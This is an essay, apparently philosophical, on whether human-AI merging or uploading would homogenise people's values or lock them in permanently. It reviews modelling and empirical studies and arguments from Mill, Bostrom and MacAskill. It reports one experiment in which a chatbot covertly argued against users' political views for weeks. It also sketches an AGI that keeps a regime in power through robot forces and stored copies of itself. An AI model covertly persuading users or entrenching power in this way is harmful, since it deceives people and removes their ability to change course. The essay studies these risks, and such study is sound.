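Values could be fixed permanently without anyone merging with a machine. MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AI to make its constitution permanent. It would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, give it control over military and police robots, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had stayed faithful. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court needed to interpret the US Constitution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add that a regime could guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones, and that AI might let countries make commitments they could never revoke.

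AI would probably be better than uploads at preserving a constitution. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before uploading does, and they think makers would have more control over the goals of a newly designed mind. An upload would keep the self-interest and changeability of the person it came from. A ruler who cared only about preserving a constitution would therefore have little reason to merge.

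Uploading would still make lock-in easier in some circumstances. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, but an accurate upload of a ruler would have the ruler's values from the start. If controlling an AI's goals proved very hard and uploading proved easier than expected, copies of people might be the more practical way to staff a permanent regime.

Merging would also give rulers a stronger motive to fix values in place. A ruler who expects to die at eighty has to care about an ideology, or about their heirs, to want the existing order to last a thousand years. MacAskill notes that a ruler who could live indefinitely would want to keep it for purely selfish reasons.

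The largest difference may be that only changes to human minds could remove the wish to overthrow a regime from everyone who might have it. An AI that enforced a constitution could make the regime hard to overthrow by watching people and punishing them, but they might go on privately disagreeing with it, and if the system ever broke down they could build something different. If the same people had edited themselves, or someone had edited them, so that they could never doubt the constitution, they would rebuild the same system.

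These points concern uploading and precise changes to the brain. An implant that controls a cursor, or a chatbot, can't make its user immortal or copy them. These shallower kinds of merger could contribute to lock-in mainly by making people's opinions more similar, which would leave the powerful with fewer values to choose from.

### Could merged minds change their values faster?

Merging might also make values change more. Finnveden and colleagues write that people's values change in response to ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and bodily conditions such as hunger. Uploading would remove hunger and could remove ageing. But an upload connected to many other minds would probably meet far more arguments than any human does, and might feel more pressure to agree with those minds.

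Uploads could also run faster than brains. If an upload had a 1% chance of changing its values in each year of its own experience, and it experienced a thousand years in every calendar year, it would have an even chance of changing its values within about 25 days. Joining with other people might speed up such changes further. Parfit's Socialist lost his convictions by fusing with a Conservative, and the two communists in Sotala and Valpola's example discovered a disagreement only after merging and studying the matter further.

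A society can change rapidly and still end in lock-in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Minds that thought a thousand times faster than ours might settle on fixed values sooner. This could be a good outcome if they settled because they had considered every serious argument. Finnveden and colleagues think all sufficiently reflective institutions might end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. It would then matter less who held power at the beginning.

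Minds might also fix their values permanently just because they have many chances to do so. Suppose a mind keeps learning and revising its opinions, but in each year of its experience it has a 1% chance of deciding to make its current values unshakeable. Once it has made that decision, it will never want to reverse it. The chance that it has fixed its values is 63% after a hundred years and more than 99% after five hundred. The values it fixed would be whichever ones it happened to hold at the time. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience five hundred years in six months.

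## Would merging make people's values more alike?

Permanently fixed values can still differ from person to person. They would become alike only if something also brought them closer together, or removed the people whose values differed.

Merging could make people's values more alike in three ways. People who all use one AI model might drift towards its answers. People with linked minds might average out their views. And if merged minds compete, the most productive kinds might displace the others, whatever the others valued. Only the shared AI model exists today, so nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots.

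### How a shared AI could mislead everyone

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to describe a feedback loop between an AI and its users. The users and the AI all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, each of them takes a measurement with some random error. Each has a private estimate, the average of its own measurements so far, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what it has learned from others. The others can see only the aggregate belief.

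A grid of numbers called the trust matrix sets how much weight each participant gives to the beliefs of the others. A weight of 0 means ignoring a belief, and 1 means taking it at face value. With one AI and two users, the matrix looks like this:

| | Trust in the AI | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI** | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| **User 1** | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| **User 2** | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

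The AI gives each user's belief the weight λ₁, each user gives the AI's belief the weight λ₂, and the users don't talk to each other.

The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that a user, Maya, makes a measurement that is too high. The AI learns from her belief and raises its estimate, which it then reports to her. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own mistake, and she becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her again.

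Whether this does lasting harm depends on the size of the group and the amount of trust. If *N* is the number of participants, including the AI, each trip from the AI to the users and back multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. The repeated evidence loses weight with each trip if this factor is below 1 and gains weight if it is above 1.

If 100 users and one AI trust each other at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. Each echo has a quarter of the weight of the previous one, so together the echoes add only a third to the weight the evidence had when it first reached the AI. The same happens to every measurement, so the errors still cancel as measurements accumulate, and everyone's aggregate belief approaches the truth.

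If they trust each other at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so a piece of evidence has four times its original weight after one round trip and 1,024 times after five. The earliest measurements have made the most round trips, so they far outweigh the later ones. Because a round trip takes two steps, everything measured after the first ten steps makes up only about a thousandth of the eventual belief. The group settles on a falsehood and becomes more and more certain of it.

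Qiu and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the private estimates, which must be a slip. A private estimate depends on nobody else, so it reaches the truth however much people trust the AI. The proof in their appendix is about the aggregate beliefs, which do go wrong. Maya could therefore find the truth by going back to her own measurements, but she has no reason to, because she doesn't know she has counted them twice.

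"False" in this model means only "not exactly true". With 100 users, a trust of 0.2 and independent errors, the group's final mistake would typically be less than a tenth as large as the error in a single measurement. The loop would make the final mistake larger if the early errors were all in the same direction, as they are when people share a prejudice.

The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With 100 users, mutual trust above 0.1 is enough, and with 10,000 users, it only has to be above 0.01. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, the number of users would cancel out of the formula. If that fixed amount were 1, beliefs would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

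### From estimates to values, and from users to linked minds

Everyone in the model ends up agreeing, both above and below the threshold, because they are all measuring the same thing. The threshold determines only whether they agree on the right answer. People's values, however, may have no common right answer.

In an adapted version of the model, each user tries to work out their own values, which differ from other people's, but still treats the AI's view as evidence. With 100 users and a trust of 0.05, people would become somewhat more alike: each person's eventual view would remain about 70% their own, and the rest would come from the AI's blend of everybody's views. At a trust of 0.2, the AI's confidence would grow to outweigh anything a person could learn by private reflection, and all 100 would approach the same blend.

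The theorem covers any network of trust, so it also applies to people who link their minds without an AI in the middle. If *n* people each give every other member the weight λ, the threshold is (*n* − 1)λ = 1. Two people would cross it only if they trusted each other more than they trusted themselves. For a hundred people, the threshold weight is just over 0.01, about a tenth of what it is when they communicate only through an AI.

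Linked people could avoid the error by keeping track of where each belief came from. If Tomas knows that Vera got her low opinion of a neighbour from him, he won't treat it as a second opinion. Keeping track would be easy if the link carried labelled messages, but harder if it carried moods and hunches. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that linked people might not know where a desire had come from. If they also couldn't tell where a belief had come from, they wouldn't know when to discount it.

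Values could also converge without anyone mistaking anything for evidence. Suppose the values of each member of a linked group move a tenth of the way towards the group's average every day. The average stays the same, but the differences between members halve within a week and fall below 1% of their original size in 44 days. Nobody knows whether linked people would adjust to one another like this, but the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains have been linked all their lives, still have different tastes in food.

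### Testing the feedback loop

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop by having a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users debate contested views. One topic was whether history would judge that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The authority read the simulated people's opinions and gave its own view, and they then updated theirs. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

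On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had gathered at about 0.9. On all four topics they ended close to 0.1 or 0.9, and eight runs of the simulation gave similar results.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. They presented the authority as an expert. They also told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may explain why the agents ended up near the extremes. The agents received no new facts about the world. Language models also seem to be more easily swayed than the people they stand in for. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that humans changed their beliefs less than the models did.

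Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts are further apart in the tree.

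The diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages fell over time among people talking to GPT-4, but rose among people talking to GPT-3.5. When OpenAI replaced earlier models with updated ones, the trend in this diversity bent downwards at all three dates with enough data. That fits the idea that models trained on newer human data feed people's own ideas back to them. For one of the three updates, though, most of the other measures showed no clear change, and one pointed upwards.

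Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest users individually. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Those two were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation per update after controlling for other factors. The fall on the main measure just missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

Even a clear fall in diversity would have been hard to interpret, because WildChat records what people talk about rather than what they believe. Someone might stop asking a chatbot about religion and ask only about tax policy without changing their faith. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments.

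### Style, opinions and values

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) distinguishes three things that AI could make uniform: people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. A language model learns to predict the next word, which favours common expressions over rare ones. If people adopt its phrasing and later models train on what those people write, the common expressions become even more common. Sourati and colleagues report that style has already become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. However, much of what they cite about perspectives concerns the opinions that models express, not those of their users.

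The best-known evidence of sameness also concerns models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a range of language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

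Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request resemble each other partly because they share a subject and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody had given people the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than a crowd's would be. Schaeffer and colleagues did find the river again, in 80.5% of the metaphors from 15 newer models.

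For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. About half of them received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which often proposed pizza and Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style (0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved Americans towards the Indians' (0.12).

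This is good evidence that AI can make writing more alike across cultures, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. A participant in Delhi who accepted the word "pizza" to finish a paid task might not have changed what they eat at home.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, come closer to measuring values by studying the opinions people express. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI. Heavy use of the AI was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the AI write.

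A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had AI models revise them. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in many directions, but the AI revisions were large and moved the essays in the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that the cars' advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks, but in the corrected version the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The student's opinion presumably stayed the same, but readers of the new version would misunderstand it. If enough people published such essays, public debate could become more uniform than people's actual views.

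In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. Their 200 American participants gave advice on real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about their priorities. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to their ties to other people. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI.

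Participants did not become detectably more alike, even though all three chatbots pushed them in the same direction. If a hundred people scattered across a field each take one step north, the distances between them stay the same. A common influence makes people's values more alike only if it has a larger effect on those whose values are furthest from the ones it promotes.

Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. Deliberate persuasion can work, then, but people may not meet much of it in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic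 income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

The hidden persuasion had few chances to work. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in that group. The researchers then added features that encouraged conversations about economics, but 40% still never heard it mention basic income.

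There is fairly good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike, and some evidence that it makes their stated opinions more alike. No study here shows a lasting convergence of values, but the experiments covered only minutes or weeks, and their participants had formed their values before chatbots existed. A child who takes every moral question to the same AI for fifteen years might be affected differently.

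### Would an implant have more influence than a chatbot?

The weak effect that Velez and colleagues found is less reassuring about deeper kinds of merger. Their chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject, but Ines's module could act every time her brother sent a message. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured faded once people were working without AI, but someone with a permanent implant might never work without it.

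People can also turn down a chatbot's suggestions. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and their essays still grew more alike. People would probably accept more suggestions if they felt like their own ideas.

A better connection between brain and machine could make people's language less uniform. Casey Harrell's speech implant favours likely words when the signals from his brain are unclear. A device that picked up his intention more precisely would rely less on guesses, so it would reproduce his unusual remarks accurately. Typing a vague request to a chatbot and accepting a finished paragraph may do more to standardise a person's language than a very good implant would.

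### Personal AIs, plural AIs and wider exposure

One reply is that people don't all need to use the same AI. A company could adapt an assistant to each user, so that a Catholic and a Marxist each get advice that suits their own commitments.

Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. This is a fair point about fixed beliefs, but they largely concede the point about uniformity, since a million small echo chambers could hold a million different views. Their model also favours personalisation more than they suggest. With one user and an AI that learns only from that user, *N* is 2 and the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1. To cross it, at least one of the two must give the other's belief more weight than its own. With 100 users, a mutual trust of just over 0.1 was enough.

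The reply works only if personalisation changes the substance of what an assistant says as well as its style. If the Catholic's assistant and the Marxist's assistant are the same model with different styles, both users may still get the same advice about when to forgive a friend or how much to sacrifice for a career.

Companies could also build models that offer a range of perspectives. Sourati and colleagues review attempts to do this, including systems in which several AI agents represent opposing viewpoints. Models can produce different perspectives on request, but they often give only a group's average opinion, and sometimes outsiders' stereotype of it. A simulated panel with one farmer, one nurse and one imam would leave out most of the disagreement within each group. Switching between companies may not help much either, because Jiang and colleagues found that their models give similar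 answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more varied, so any user can get some of that variety by asking for it. But people have to want it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, users' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so people may not know when they need a second perspective.

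Defenders of merging can also argue that closer links would expose people to more views than they meet now. Some chatbot experiments support this. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that polarisation fell when American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that took an unexpected position, such as by posing as a member of their own party who disagreed with them. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared an AI that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground, and concluded that the design affected how people came to feel about the other side.

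However, polarisation can fall because Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less while still disagreeing, or because they all move to the same position in the middle. The first change loses nothing of value, but in the second, exposure to more views reduces the range of views people hold. A link between minds could have either effect, depending on whether people used it to understand one another or to settle their differences.

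### When competition removes the alternatives

None of these replies would help if people with unusual values simply lost out to others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how this could happen to uploads:

1. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect them with modules from other minds.
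3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and this encourages everyone to adopt the standard.
4. Uploads start to buy these services instead of keeping the abilities themselves. In the end they hire "executive-modules" to examine their goals and run their lives.
5. Uploads who would rather do things for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

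People can use the same modules and still have different values, just as a charity and a casino can use the same accounting software. The executive module is different because it has to determine what someone's goals imply when they conflict. If millions of uploads used the same one, they would all come to weigh ambition against family in the same way.

Bostrom worries less about people becoming alike than about two other outcomes. In the first, a society of specialised modules might be rich and clever but contain nobody who was conscious. In the second, the workers are conscious, but competition rewards endless drudgery over humour, love, art and play. The second would narrow values more directly. A devout musician and an atheist dancer might have very different values, but both would lose their place to someone who never wanted to stop working.

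Bostrom doesn't predict whether minds built from standard modules would replace human-like minds. A language module might have to fit a mathematics module so closely that standard parts would hardly work. In that case, roughly human-like minds could remain the most efficient. He doubts that art and play would survive as ways to show off ability, like a peacock's tail, because an auditor could check an upload's abilities directly and with fewer resources.

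Bostrom points out that a group can lose a competition without dying out. Suppose that 99% of uploads value leisure and their numbers grow by 10% a year, while the other 1% care only about growth and increase by 20% a year. The two groups are equal in size after 53 years. After 106 years, the leisure-lovers are down to about 1% of the population, but there are more than 20,000 times as many of them as at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the faster-growing group would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. But it is a much smaller loss of variety than extinction, so long as the majority leaves the minority alone.

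Laws could change which minds succeed. Bostrom thinks a ban on outsourcing mental functions would be crude and costly. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the capacity for a worthwhile life. But a country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that didn't. He concludes that if competition does favour minds without that capacity, only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could stop it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship or even a widely shared moral code. A dictatorship might not protect people whose values differed from its own.

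## Do the autonomy and lock-in objections support each other?

A world government that protected unusual minds from competition would need great power, which it might use to lock in everyone's values. Critics of merging who want to protect people's freedom and keep values open to change may therefore have to choose between the two. In other circumstances, losing either makes losing the other much worse.

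### Four societies

Each of these imagined societies has ten thousand members:

- In the first, brain links connect people who can switch them off at will. They share sights and memories all day and still argue about religion and how to bring up children.
- In the second, uploads live separately and hold all the power there is. Each has chosen different values and edited themselves so that they will never give them up.
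- In the third, people without implants or links ask the same AI adviser about everything important and do what it recommends. Its maker updates it every year, and everyone's opinions change with it.
- In the fourth, everyone has fused into one mind, which constantly questions its beliefs and often changes them.

| Society | Does it end individuality? | Does it undermine autonomy? | Does it make values alike? | Does it lock values in? |
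|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked people who disagree | No | No, if they control their own links | No | No |
| Separate uploads with frozen values | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Unmerged people with one adviser | No | Probably | Yes | No, as long as the adviser keeps changing |
| One fused mind that revises its values | Yes | It ends the original people's autonomy, but the new mind may govern itself | Yes, since only one mind is left | No |

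The uploads hold widely varied values, but none of them will ever adopt new ones. Whether they are autonomous depends on the theory of autonomy. They meet Frankfurt's standard because each upload wholeheartedly endorses its values, but not Dworkin's, which requires that people be able to question what they want.

None of the four objections follows from merging alone, and lock-in and lost individuality can each occur without the other. The objections partly overlap, because fusing everyone into a single mind would also end variety in values. But a population that fused into a hundred minds could still hold a hundred different sets of values.

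John Stuart Mill's defence of individuality suggests that losing autonomy and having fixed values could make each other more dangerous, even if merging causes them independently. Similarly, a building with locked exits and no smoke alarms is much more dangerous than a building with only one of those faults.

### Mill's experiments of living

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that societies find better ways to live by letting people try different ones. People are fallible, so a custom may rest on too little experience or on misunderstood experience. It may also suit most people but not the person who has to follow it. Someone has to live differently before others can see how it turns out. Mill called such trials "experiments of living". He expected few of them to improve on established practice, which is a reason to want many of them. He also thought people usually notice the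 faults in their own way of life when they meet someone unlike themselves.

Mill wrote that a free society has as many possible "independent centres of improvement" as it has individuals. Merging could reduce that number. Two people who fuse become one centre, and ten thousand people who follow the same adviser might amount to little more than one, even though they are still separate people.

Mill also believed that uniformity becomes harder to resist as it spreads. If people wait to resist until everyone lives in nearly the same way, they will find any departure from the norm monstrous, and before long they will be unable to imagine one. On this theory, values could become fixed without any machine. Mill's main example does not support it well, though. He claimed that China had stood still for thousands of years because its institutions made people alike, but in that time China had invented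 printing, gunpowder and paper money.

Mill wrote that custom in his day allowed people to change, "provided all change together", as when everyone adopts a new fashion in clothes. He thought such change was rarely improvement, because the same idea of what is better would not strike everyone at the same moment. People in the society with one AI adviser also change together. Their values change every year, but for the AI maker's reasons, and none of them has tried the new values first.

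### How many independent judges?

Mill counted individuals, but people who grow up with the same books and teachers make many of the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a group of similar ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the judges always err together.

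The formula is based on how far the judges' average is likely to be from the truth. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* judges has an error variance of *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, and the average of *m* independent judges has an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting these variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

A thousand judges whose errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.1 are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent judges. Their average is typically about 32% as far from the truth as a single judge's opinion, compared with 3% for a thousand independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so even a million would count as just under 10.

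The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that each opinion gets equal weight. It also assumes that the question has a right answer, which people dispute when the question is about values.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

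On the same kinds of task, groups of ten people were equivalent to about four to six independent people, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. So 0.1 is a realistic figure for people, at least for judging sentences. However, Kohli treated the majority answer among 100 people as correct, so errors that most people shared did not count as mistakes. This makes people look more independent than they are.

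If relying on the same AI raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.39, the effective number of independent judges in a large society would fall from 10 to 2.6. Copies of one uploaded mind might count for little more than the original. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that three AI trading signals, correlated at 0.96, were equivalent to only 1.03 independent signals.

Defenders of merging can also use the formula to reply to Mill. Ten hiveminds that erred independently would be worth as much as a thousand people, or even eight billion, whose errors correlate at 0.1. By this measure, it matters that some minds stay separate, but not that every person does. One excellent judge might do better still, as the best model did on one of Kohli's tests, where it was right 84.2% of the time and the panel's majority 77.7%. But Kohli could identify the best model only because the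 test came with an answer key, and there is no answer key for values.

Mill also wanted people to discover new ways of living, and the formula measures only how well they judge the ones they know. One person's discovery is enough if everyone else can adopt it. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a better way to live. If a million people try separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If ten hiveminds try once each with the same odds, the chance is 0.001%. To match the million people, each hivemind would have to run 100,000 separate experiments. It could perhaps do this by making copies of itself that lived apart and developed differently, but that would restore much of the individuality the merger had ended.

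A loss of individuality would matter much less if a society had unlimited time to find its mistakes. Suppose one society has a 10% chance each year of recognising a serious moral error, and another, whose members are more alike, has a 1% chance. If both stay open to change, they will almost certainly recognise it eventually, though the second will take about ten times as long on average. If values lock in after 50 years, the first society has a 99% chance of recognising the error in time and the second only about 39%.

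The two objections support each other because a uniform society is more likely to lock in a mistake, and lock-in makes the damage from uniformity permanent.

### Letting people fix their own values

The objections conflict when people want to fix their own values. Noor, a hypothetical upload, has opposed torture all her life. She fears that sometime in the next ten thousand years someone will talk her into accepting it, so she asks an engineer to make her opposition permanent.

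Respect for Noor's autonomy seems to require letting her do it. She understands the change, nobody has pressured her, and she wants to alter her own mind. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill notes that leaving values open can even look reckless, since people who care about democracy would not want to risk a fascist regime taking over later. He adds that a fascist could use the same argument against democracy.

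Mill thought that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, but Noor's choice to bind her future self to her present opinions is only weakly comparable. She would give up the ability to change her mind about one subject and could still act as she liked on every other. People who take lifelong vows attempt something similar, though they can break them.

Noor's choice would matter more to others if she also governed a planet. Her subjects would have to live indefinitely under a ruler whose views no argument could change, without having agreed to it. The law could let people freeze their values but bar those who do from powerful offices, much as it bars judges from deciding cases in which they have a financial stake. That would protect everyone else while leaving Noor free to edit herself. But somebody would have to find out which rulers had edited themselves, and be strong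 enough to remove them.

### Who would keep the future open?

MacAskill describes a similar problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* that support free speech and more political experimentation. In these passages, MacAskill also supports international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

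These measures would help make possible what MacAskill calls the "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as fixing values or settling other stars.

Hanson objects that any power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself cause lock-in. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but he expects this to happen much faster if central organisations regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He doesn't accuse MacAskill of this, but he thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change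 values in the past.

An inspector who can read Noor's code to check whether she has frozen her values can also see what those values are. A government could set up such inspections to stop people from freezing their values, and later use the inspections to find dissenters.

Hanson's warning gives a reason to prefer safeguards that need little central power. For example, a law could require engineers to wait fifty years before making a permanent edit, and many separate courts could enforce it. Noor might still get what she wanted, and nobody would need the power to inspect every mind in the world. The warning doesn't show that leaving everything to competition would be safer, since Bostrom described how competition alone could displace minds that value leisure or art.

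In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a more general aim. A viatopia is a stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible version of it. He compares society to a teenager who has no idea what to do with their life but knows that a good education will keep their options open.

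MacAskill distinguishes this aim from utopianism, which tries to design the ideal society in advance, and from solving the most urgent problems one at a time. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes:

- material abundance and scientific knowledge;
- very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war;
- a wide range of possible futures;
- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values;
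- debates in which better arguments win over time;
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

The last condition brings back the lock-in paradox, because arrangements that a tyrant can't overturn may also be hard for a wiser society to replace. The list is still useful for comparing mergers. A brain link that people can remove keeps many futures possible, and it might help people reflect if it showed them how others live. Fusing everyone into one mind would end debate between separate people and might be impossible to undo.

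The goal of keeping options open could also divide critics of merging. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, describes two opposed views. On the "humanity forever" view, a great future must have recognisably human values, while on the other it must differ radically from humanity today. Someone who opposes merging because it would make people less human holds something like the first view. They want some values never to change, so they can object to locking in the wrong values but not to lock-in itself.

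### Would agreement be progress?

If merging led people to agree about values, that might be a loss or an improvement. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts. If they are right, people who come to agree may be learning those facts, in which case the loss of variety is no more regrettable than the decline of the belief that slavery is acceptable. Antirealists deny that there are such facts. Subjectivists, who are often classed as antirealists, believe that what is right depends on people's own attitudes, or on the attitudes they would have after reflection.

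Some realists think history supports them. Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that this is best explained by people's ability to come to know objective moral facts. Hassan (2019) disputes this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Michael Huemer thinks the worldwide shift towards liberal values happened because people discovered moral truths by intuition, while Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that antirealism explains the shift better.

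People can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church. Under intense pressure from the US government, the Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Liberal values may likewise have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not last in a very different economy.

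Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, even with help from very capable AI. If moral realism is true, the correct morality may be so strange that people would avoid learning it, or would not want to follow it once they had. If subjectivism is true, people who reflect may not arrive at the same values. Their values could diverge like the paths of two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Uploads who could edit themselves could change their values in even more ways, so merging might make values more varied in the long run.

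The two authors therefore place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values bargain so that each gets most of what they care about. One group might turn the Milky Way into a pleasant home for people much like us, while another filled distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible. This would require people with the right values to still exist and have some bargaining power.

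Suppose 1% of people have the right values. A ruling group of a thousand people chosen at random would almost certainly include some of them, but a group of ten would have a 90% chance of including none. A commenter, OscarD, replying to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), pointed out that a small group could also contain an unusually high proportion of such people. On average, they hold 1% of the power in either case. But if a small minority can achieve a lot by trading, going from no power to a little matters much more than going from a little to slightly more. Spreading power among many separate people is then safer than giving it to a few, or to one fused mind.

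OscarD was also more hopeful about persuasion, arguing that even if most people never look for moral truth, a few who do might gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that false views might spread more easily than true ones.

Carl Shulman made a different criticism in response to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). He argued that futures in which people converge on the right values are worth far more than other futures, so it makes sense to concentrate on protecting those, for instance from a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill largely agreed for cases where a good future depends on people finding the right values. If Shulman is right, lock-in is a more serious objection to merging than homogenisation. People who are persuaded of the truth lose nothing worth keeping, but if their values are locked in before they are persuaded,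 they may never reach it.

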